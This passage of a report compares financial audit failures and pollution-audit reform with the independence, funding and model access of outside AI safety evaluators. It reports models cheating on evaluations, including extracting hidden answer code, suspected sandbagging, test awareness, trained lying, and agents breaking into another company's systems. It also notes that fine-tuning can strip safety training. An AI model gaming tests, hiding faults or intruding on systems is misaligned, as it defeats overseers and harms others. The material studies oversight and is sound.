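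The fraud ended in July 2012, as the Association was starting to collect balances electronically from banks, which made the post office box useless. By then, Peregrine claimed to hold more than $220 million in customer funds but actually held about $5.1 million, according to Legal Newsline's *CFTC alleges fraud on part of Peregrine Financial*. Wasendorf attempted suicide on 9 July and left a note admitting the fraud. A court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

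Wirecard, a German payments company, said that business partners in Asia processed payments on its behalf and that a trustee managed the accounts holding the money it earned from this. By 2019 the supposed balance was €1.9 billion, roughly a quarter of Wirecard's total assets. The audit firm EY had approved the company's financial statements for about a decade. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard, and that between 2016 and 2018 it had not checked directly with the Singapore bank where the money was supposed to be.

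After earlier articles in the same newspaper, Wirecard hired a second audit firm, KPMG, to investigate. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify about €1 billion of the balances. By then Wirecard was saying the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines under a new trustee. In June both banks said the documents EY held were false and Wirecard was not a customer. Wirecard said on 22 June that the money probably didn't exist, and it filed for insolvency three days later. Markus Braun, its former chief executive, denied the fraud charges against him at a trial that opened in Munich in December 2022.

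A trustee's letter is weaker evidence than a bank's, because the client may have chosen the trustee and the trustee may only be repeating what the client said. Even a document from inside a bank can be false. One of the Philippine banks blamed a false certificate on a rogue employee.

### Control of the letter

American auditors now work under PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to company years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The PCAOB first inherited, then replaced, a standard that was more than 30 years old. One reason, given in the Federal Register (2023), was that its inspectors kept finding problems with auditors' confirmations, and that some enforcement cases involved auditors who had lost control of the process. (Inspectors can only find such problems if they can read the audit files, which China refused to allow for years.)

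Under the new standard, the auditor must choose which items to confirm, send the requests directly to the bank and receive its replies directly. She must also make sure each request is properly addressed to someone who knows the answer. If she learns that this person may be biased or under pressure to mislead her, she must take that into account. An auditor who properly checked the address would have caught Wasendorf's post office box, and one who considered bias should at least have been wary of Wirecard's trustee.

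The PCAOB also lists signs of tampering, such as a reply from a different address or one that doesn't identify the sender. If the bank sends its reply to anyone other than the auditor, she must ask the bank to resend it directly to her. If the bank doesn't, she must treat the request as unanswered and look for other evidence. A reply given only by telephone also counts as no reply.

Some confirmation requests state the balance and ask whether the bank agrees. Others leave a blank for the bank to fill in, which may produce better evidence because a clerk can't simply sign the form, but fewer recipients answer them. A third type, called a negative confirmation, asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. The PCAOB does not accept these as sufficient on their own. Silence could mean that the figure is right, that nobody read the letter, or that it went to an address controlled by the audited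 company's chief executive.

For cash held by others, the auditor must obtain a confirmation or look directly at the bank's information, for instance on its secure website. If cash is a significant risk and she does neither, she must tell the audit committee, the part of the company's board that oversees the audit.

Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing. One of these, ISA 505, also makes the auditor responsible for choosing whom to ask, addressing and sending the requests, and having the replies sent directly to her. If a client forbids a request, the auditor must ask why, test the explanation and seek other evidence. If the refusal is unreasonable, or she can't find good evidence elsewhere, she must inform the people who oversee the company's management and consider how the missing evidence affects her audit opinion. ISA 505 has no general requirement to confirm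 cash, so it leaves more to the auditor's judgement than the American standard does. According to IAS Plus' *PCAOB AS 2310*, the international standards did not change when the American one did.

Electronic services have made it much harder for an audited company to tamper with bank confirmations. The auditor sends a request through a service that already has a contact at the bank, and the bank replies through the same service. But the auditor then has to trust the service. In 2022, The Trusted Professional, a publication of New York's society of accountants, reported a PCAOB warning that auditors must satisfy themselves that a service's controls are reliable. Auditors may have little choice of service, because some banks and other confirming parties reply only through a particular one.

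Under AS 2310, the auditor must find out how the confirmation service prevents interception and alteration, and whether those controls work. She must also examine the service's relationship with the client. If the client could override the controls, perhaps because it owns part of the service or has a contract that gives it special rights, she may not use the service. This applies even if she has no reason to think the client has ever overridden them.

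### Madoff and the custody rule

A bank confirmation shows how much money was in an account on one day, but a client that controls the account can empty it the next. A stronger remedy is to place the assets with an independent custodian that keeps its own records and answers the auditor directly.

Bernard Madoff's clients did not have this protection, because his New York firm managed their investments, claimed to buy and hold shares for them, and sent out the statements. When he was arrested in December 2008, the statements showed about $65 billion in clients' accounts. Most of this was invented profit, but clients had also lost between $17 billion and $20 billion that they had paid in. The fraud had lasted for decades, and it collapsed because clients asked for about $7 billion back during the financial crisis. Madoff couldn't pay them and confessed to his sons.

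Madoff's supposed holdings could have been checked against an outside record, the books of the Depository Trust Company, the central depository where American brokers' shareholdings normally appear. The holdings were not there. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had examined or investigated Madoff several times without checking his trades with an independent party. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the depository, but they never checked it. He later told the inspector general that he had expected them to call the depository and had thought he would be caught.

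The SEC's custody rule already required investment advisers with control over clients' money or securities to generally keep them with a "qualified custodian", such as a bank or a registered broker. Madoff's firm was itself a registered broker, so it could qualify as custodian of the assets it managed. The rule also called for surprise examinations by an accountant, but an adviser could avoid them if the custodian sent statements directly to clients. That exemption made sense when the custodian was independent, but when the adviser and the custodian were the same firm, clients received the adviser's own figures.

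The SEC tightened its custody rule in December 2009. Advisers must now make enquiries that give them good reason to believe the custodian sends clients statements at least every three months. Most advisers with custody must also have an independent accountant carry out a surprise examination once a year, on a date that the accountant chooses and varies from year to year. The accountant checks the holdings with the custodian, asks a sample of clients whether their records agree, and must tell the SEC within one business day of finding a material discrepancy.

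An adviser whose only control over clients' money is the power to deduct its fees is exempt from the surprise examination, and an investment fund can usually send its investors audited annual accounts instead. The SEC still allows advisers to act as their own custodians or use an affiliated company, but those that do must hire an accountant whom the PCAOB inspects regularly and obtain a yearly report on the custodian's internal controls. These conditions would have made Madoff's arrangement much harder to sustain. His auditor ran a tiny suburban practice, was not subject to PCAOB inspection, and later pleaded guilty to charges that included falsifying audit reports.

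### What a custodian cannot settle

A custodian may be formally independent and still do what the client wants. Peregrine's money was at U.S. Bank, a large national bank that Wasendorf did not own. According to the CFTC's complaint, the bank let him restrict information about the customers' account to himself, and its computer system carried the note "no account balance confirmations authorized on acct". The bank allegedly also let him use customers' money for his private aeroplane, restaurant and divorce settlement. Its staff thought it important to keep his goodwill because he had been a valued customer for more than 30 years. U.S. Bank settled the case in 2015 for $18 million.

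A custodian is safer when it owes its duties to the people whose assets it holds and the audited firm cannot stop it from answering an auditor. A custodian affiliated with the audited firm is under more pressure to oblige it, so an outside accountant has to provide much of the protection that separate custody was supposed to provide. Collusion is harder to deal with. A custodian that lies consistently to the auditor, the regulator and the owners of the assets can defeat a confirmation, however carefully the auditor directs the request. The auditor's best chance of detecting the lie is then to check another record that the custodian doesn't control, such as the depository's books in Madoff's case.

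Even an honest custodian may know that an asset exists without knowing its value. Suppose it holds a million shares in a private company that an adviser values at $10 each. The custodian can confirm the number of shares, but the $10 million valuation may be the adviser's own guess. Besides its forged bank account, Parmalat recorded a €497 million investment in Epicurum, a Cayman Islands fund, and treated it as equivalent to cash. According to Ferrarini and Giudici, Deloitte could not give an opinion on the investment's true value. Proof that Parmalat owned the stake would not have solved that problem. Parmalat promised to sell the investment at once, then announced that the fund could not pay out.

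Custodians also can't report on what they never received. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider asking a client's bank about loans and guarantees as well as deposits. This can help auditors find debts to that bank, but not debts to a bank they don't know about. Similarly, an independent custodian of AI models could not produce a model that the company had never deposited.

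## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An independent custodian can stop a client from forging evidence, but the client usually still chooses the auditor who examines it. Peregrine's auditor worked alone and Madoff's ran a tiny practice, and the clients probably did not choose them for their thoroughness. A reputation for leniency can bring an auditor more clients.

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited party chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

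### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the air and waste water, and report to both the plant and the regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

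These safeguards did not work. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of 24,000. Auditors and plants said that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. At those prices, auditors probably often skipped measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and did little more than formally review them.

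To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent engineers unannounced to some of the same plants to measure the same pollutants. Auditors reported that particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys were within the legal limit at 93% of plants, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported readings within the limit about 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did.

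The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in Gujarat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The rest had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the share that would be checked but not which readings.

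In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. They compared each auditor's readings with the back-checks, pollutant by pollutant, and averaged the differences into one score. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to roughly five. Plants knew the date of the auditor's visit in advance both with and without the reform, so cleaning up for the visit can't explain much of the difference, though it might account for some of the original 29 points.

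Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more violations at plants that had not hired them. So better auditors volunteering for the reform can't explain the difference either.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reform. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate by a third to a half.

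The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases below one and a half times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to lose from an accurate report.

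### What the experiment can separate

The researchers tested the reform as a whole because the sample was too small to test each part separately. The experiment therefore cannot show whether random assignment would have worked without back-checks, or how much the central pool contributed.

The evidence on two parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the reform fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when pay for accuracy began. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after engineers back-checked one of their clients. Extra income alone doesn't seem to have made auditors honest, since audit firms working under both systems had the extra money whichever plant they were auditing, but reported differently depending on the system.

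Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and take a bribe as well. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, even an independent auditor might invent the numbers.

The package also relied on access and penalties that the old system already provided. Auditors, and the engineers who checked their work, could enter the plants and take their own samples from the chimney and the waste pipe. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. If plants had supplied the samples instead, randomly assigned, well-paid auditors would have accurately reported the contents of samples the plants had chosen.

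Even with these penalties, about 30% of the plants under the reform filed no audit each year, much the same as before. Some had closed or claimed an exemption, but the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were avoiding audits. Changing who paid the auditor did not bring in plants that avoided audits altogether.

### Who pays AI evaluators

Most AI evaluators work by invitation from the company they evaluate, and their funding varies. METR, the non-profit evaluator that checked one company's redactions, relies mainly on donations. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which companies bill for the use of their models.

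Refusing payment has not made METR wholly independent. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR acknowledged that free use of models and access to unreleased ones "incentivize a cordial relationship" with the companies. Critics have also pointed to its ties to investors and staff at Anthropic. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that when METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

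Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two firms had also formed a joint business group in December 2025, when Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude.

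Accenture therefore has two conflicts of interest. It may want to keep the evaluation contract, and it earns money by helping other companies adopt the product it is evaluating. The second conflict would remain even if a neutral fund paid for the evaluation, because a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's consulting business.

Under the test of independence in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might pass, since it has many other clients. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter with a stricter test. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter said that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the leading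 AI companies. Accenture would have more trouble passing that test. It would have the same problem if it evaluated OpenAI instead, because it announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted.

A company can also try to buy the evaluator. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times in the summer of 2026 with Goodfire, a startup that studies the internal workings of AI models, about buying it. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* that the price discussed was more than four times Goodfire's valuation that February. There was no deal, reportedly because Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed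 independent and had several developers as customers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

In November OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors that would work inside the company. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so much of the work is closer to advice than to an audit. Still, an evaluator whose owners might sell it to the company under review has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if it charges nothing. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. A similar rule could bar a company from buying a firm that recently evaluated it.

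The field is small, so the same names recur. METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, each work with both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's team inside Anthropic has six people. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff, because judging the companies' safety arguments requires people who could otherwise work on the companies' research.

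### Not inviting an evaluator back

A company can punish an evaluator for criticism, even one it has never paid, by not inviting it to test the next model. The evaluator may then find it harder to attract donors and staff, who are drawn by its access to systems that outsiders can't examine. The company doesn't have to threaten anyone or give a reason.

Suppose a company invites lenient evaluators back 90% of the time after each report and blunt ones 60% of the time. A lenient evaluator will then get nine more invitations on average before the company drops it, and a blunt one will get 1.5. If the company starts with ten of each, about seven lenient evaluators and two blunt ones will remain after three rounds. The group becomes mostly lenient even though the company hasn't persuaded any evaluator to change its reports.

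In two current arrangements, the AI company will decide on further access after it has seen how the evaluator behaves, though there are ordinary reasons to start with limited access, such as testing whether an evaluator can keep secrets. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio wider access after SecureBio finishes its present review. The newsletter thezvi reports that a second METR assessment at OpenAI depends on the two organizations agreeing on its scope.

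OpenAI chose METR in November, after METR had helped document how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is some evidence that companies don't automatically retaliate against critical auditors. However, OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower than METR had proposed. A company that would be embarrassed to exclude a well-known critic can still limit what that critic examines.

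A company can also limit an auditor's testing time. SecureBio wrote in its report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it had agreed to five business days of testing and received four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, they often need at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

### Other ways to choose and pay

One alternative is a levy that AI companies would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue. The fund would then hire the evaluators. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and that it is paying Accenture directly because no such system exists yet. Its planned spending averages at least $200 million a year, so finding the money may be easier than agreeing on who controls it. If the companies ran the fund jointly, they could agree to stop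 hiring an evaluator that criticized them.

Gujarat's current system suggests that a fund isn't strictly necessary. According to J-PAL, the regulator introduced statewide software in 2015 that assigns auditors at random, and the plants pay a fixed fee. A plant that pays its auditor but can't choose the auditor or change the fee has little to bargain with.

Public funding would also let evaluators work without company money. METR already receives support from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But a government may want its own country's AI companies to succeed, or may cut an evaluator's funding after an unwelcome report. Several public and private funders would probably be safer than one.

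Mandatory auditor rotation looks weak by itself. Gujarat's old three-year limit forced plants to change auditors but let them choose the next one, so a plant could go from one lenient auditor to another. Rotation would help more if someone else chose the auditor, though frequent changes would waste what an evaluator had learned about a company's systems.

The main objection to assigning evaluators is that there are too few experts. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms available, and they all did much the same work. AI evaluators are more specialised, so a lottery might send a biology specialist to test a model's hacking ability. If only two organisations can do a job and one has business ties to the company, only one is eligible, so the choice can't be random.

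If only one evaluator is qualified, a regulator or an independent fund could still assign it. Random choice helps prevent favouritism by whoever makes the assignments, but it matters more that the company can't refuse or dismiss the evaluator. Where no single organisation has all the skills, Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting. Where learning a client's affairs is expensive, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year. Better terms might also attract more evaluators, since more auditors volunteered for the Gujarat reform than it could use. In AI that would take time, because the companies are bidding for the same people.

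Back-checks would be harder to apply to AI than the payment rules. Gujarat's auditors and engineers used the same equipment and standard procedures, so a large disagreement was a reasonable sign of bad work. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement on method, and two honest teams may get different results because one is better at drawing out what a model can do. Paying evaluators for agreement could then teach them to copy one another. But a saved checkpoint, unlike a factory's smoke, does not change from week to week, so a second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests on the same model if the company kept the checkpoint and gave them access.

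## What evaluators can find at each level of access to an AI model

A second team given a saved checkpoint could repeat only the tests its access allowed. With black-box access, the team could send the model questions and read the answers. With grey-box access, it could also see some of the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. With white-box access, it could inspect and alter everything inside the model.

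A company can also limit the information and time it gives evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these separately from access to the model, since a company may provide plenty of one and little of another. Information includes details of the training data, the deployed product's tools and hidden instructions, the company's own test results and its safety measures. For example, an evaluator who knows which dangerous topics the company removed from the training data can test whether the removal worked.

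Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels, AL1 to AL3. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and the levels are meant to make that word more precise.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, chain of thought, checkpoints, versions without safety training, filters on or off | AL1 plus word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, retraining on the evaluator's data, filter verdicts | AL2 plus all internal activity, retraining by the evaluator's own method, direct access to filters |
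| Information | Hidden instructions, topics in the training data, summary of internal tests, description of safety measures | AL1 plus detailed test methods and deployment settings | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Release decisions that depend on the results |

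The match between these levels and the Code is their own interpretation. They consider AL1 the minimum the Code requires and AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. Yet AL1 is already more than many evaluators get, mainly because it includes the 20 business days.

The terms for levels of model access also vary in meaning between papers. Charnock and colleagues count retraining the model on the evaluator's data as grey-box access, while *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats such retraining as requiring something close to full access. An audit report should therefore list what the evaluator could do with the model.

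### Questions and answers

An evaluator with black-box access can give the model exams and long tasks. She can also try to jailbreak it, or trick it into answering requests it should refuse. Her findings depend heavily on which version she gets. The public version may refuse a question about growing a dangerous virus, but she can't tell from the refusal whether it could have answered. Companies therefore sometimes supply a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, and switch off the filters that screen requests and answers.

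In July 2026, Anthropic reported testing whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. The finished model refused. The helpful-only version, which isn't trained to refuse harmful requests, tried and fell well short of the ability needed. Its failure is much better evidence that the model couldn't run such a campaign than the finished model's refusal. Anthropic ran this test itself, and an outside evaluator would need access to both versions to repeat it.

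OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes similar conditions for outside evaluators. Cybersecurity and biology evaluators tested models with and without safety measures, and several organisations could read the models' chains of thought. By default, however, OpenAI offers only models meant for the public or ready for release. It gives deeper access when an evaluation needs it, but in practice OpenAI itself decides how much access is needed.

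Access to the chain of thought can make a poor test score easier to interpret. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which evaluators call sandbagging. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was probably not sandbagging and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's written answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, although the reliability of such answers depends on the company giving them.

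Even generous black-box access doesn't guarantee a clear result. METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Access to the model's weights might not have helped much, because the problem was how to score the cheating.

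METR also worries that a future model may show fewer faults because it has learned to hide them, and says that ruling this out would take deep access to a company's internal systems. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Some researchers feared that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. If they are right, evaluators with black-box access are losing one of their best sources of evidence.

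Some faults are almost impossible to find from outside. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request contains a particular sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and trying them all at a million a second would take about three million years. Casper and colleagues add that a black-box evaluator can't study a model separately from its filters. A dangerous model behind a good filter may look safe until someone gets past the filter. A company that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

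### Signals from inside the model

A language model generates text by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Grey-box access may let an evaluator see those probabilities. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it, but if a million users ask, about 100 will get it. If she can obtain the probability of each token in that answer, she can calculate how likely the whole answer is, even if it never appears in her tests.

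She may also see the filters' outputs, so she can tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. She can learn more if she can fine-tune the model, which means retraining it on her own examples. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety training. By doing the same, she can learn what a thief, or a customer the company allows to fine-tune the model, could get from it.

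Charnock and colleagues note that some companies have already given outsiders parts of this access, letting them fine-tune models, adjust how the models pick words or view word probabilities. One reason for caution is that the probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. A grey-box evaluator still sees only the signals the company has chosen to expose, so she may miss a fault that shows up elsewhere in the model.

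### The whole model

With white-box access, an evaluator can calculate gradients, which show how a slight change to any part of the input or the weights would change the output. She can use them to search for requests that make the model fail, which is usually much faster than guessing, though she may still miss a well-hidden trigger. She can also alter the model's internal activity while it answers. For instance, if a pattern of activity seems to represent deception, she can suppress it and see whether the model becomes more honest.

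Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an evaluator run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights. They also argue for "outside-the-box" access to material such as source code, training data and internal test results. An evaluator may find a fault by studying the weights, but she is more likely to find its cause in these records.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights the company keeps private. But thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models under the agreement signed in November 2026. Their main task is to monitor and debug training runs.

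### How long evaluators get

Under the EU's Code, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for evaluators to test for most serious risks with most testing methods. Charnock and colleagues say that in one to three weeks, evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses with existing tests, and rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that companies and evaluators had disclosed. An AI model did much of the research and the blogger spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain mistakes. These are some of them:

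| Model and release date | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
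| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, the closest any of these came to the Code's figure. The disclosed times may not be typical. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists tests by at least four other outside bodies, but miclchen gives a time only for SecureBio.

Evaluators used to have more time to test models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which drew on an April 2025 Financial Times report, said that GPT-4 was tested for six months in 2023, while some evaluators were getting only a few days two years later. Testing periods seem to have stayed short since then. Apollo had only about three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026, according to the blog of MindStudio, a software vendor. The blog is weak evidence for the exact figure.

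A short access window can prevent an audit altogether. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and gave no formal assessment. A longer window, such as four weeks, adds delay, and the company may keep changing the model during that time, so the version tested may differ from the one released.

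A government can also control access to a model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to have American authorities test their latest models before sharing them with other countries. The models, released in September 2026, were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company had confirmed the report when ITPro published. Earlier that month, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute, whose director said that no organisation outside the United States had received it.

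Access had been much wider a year earlier. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers models from several stages of development, non-public configurations, and data from its filters. The researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences. An evaluator who gets the model only after release can still find faults, but too late to affect the launch.

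### Three simulated audits

Most arguments about access compare what different techniques can do in principle. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much each kind of access improved an audit, and whether more queries or computing power could make up for less access.

The researchers used a probe as the auditor. A probe is a small neural network, which they trained on cases with known answers and then tested on new ones. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. At the lowest level of access, the probe had only the audited model's final answer. The researchers then gave it access to the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer, and after that to the layers one at a time, starting with the one closest to the output. They also varied the number of queries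 and the size of the probe, which they used to represent the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

The first audit measured a fairness gap, such as the difference between a model's loan approval rates for men and women. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and let the probe make between 4 and 100 queries. With larger probes, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. More access to the model cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

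Queries matter so much here because a gap measured on only a few applicants is imprecise. If a model approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and the auditor checks *n* applicants from each, the standard error of the measured gap is √(0.6 × 0.4/*n* + 0.4 × 0.6/*n*). That is 49 percentage points with two applicants per group and about 10 with 50. Looking inside the model adds little, because the gap is defined by the model's answers. The benefit of a larger probe may partly reflect the researchers' choice of method, since an auditor could subtract one approval rate from the other, which takes very little computing power.

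The second audit tested whether a probe could catch a company substituting answers. When an auditor asks about an applicant whom the model would reject, the company could instead run a similar applicant whom the model would accept, and report that result. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small models, and chose each substitute applicant to resemble the original and to get a similarly confident answer.

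They scored the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen substituted answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1.

When the probe had access only to yes-or-no predictions, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged across query counts and probe sizes, access to the raw score added 0.08, the layer nearest the output 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains brought the average to only about 0.69. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the predictions.

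In this test, the company handed over the real internal activity from the wrong applicant, so the probe could look for a mismatch with the question. A more determined company might fabricate the internal activity as well. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing an answer, but they didn't test it. (Even genuine activity wouldn't prove that the company was using the same model for its customers.)

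The third audit used four real language models with published weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Hidden instructions told the models either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

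| Transcripts used for training | Without internal layers | With one internal layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Goyal and colleagues report three of these AUROC scores, and the fourth follows from their finding that, without internal layers, the extra transcripts added about 0.17. Thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for the missing layer. Further layers added 0.01 or less each on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Mistral was an exception, since deeper layers continued to help and more transcripts could replace them.

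A lie detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can still raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. It might, for example, catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it will flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies, so only about 15% of its alarms will be correct.

The probes also did much worse on unfamiliar lies. In the first new setting, a model falsely denied knowing something when the user stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, and in the third it misdescribed itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie but only 0.67 on the new ones. In the second setting, the probes for Llama and Mistral fell to about chance. More transcripts often made the results on new lies slightly worse, and in the second setting so did more access.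 The probes had probably learned to recognise traces of the instruction to lie, which don't appear when a model lies for some other reason.

### Whether other resources can replace access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient for a rigorous audit. The substitution test strongly supports this claim, because no number of queries helped an auditor who saw only predictions. The lie test also supports it, although access to one layer gave most of the benefit. For fairness gaps, however, black-box access with enough queries was nearly as good as seeing everything.

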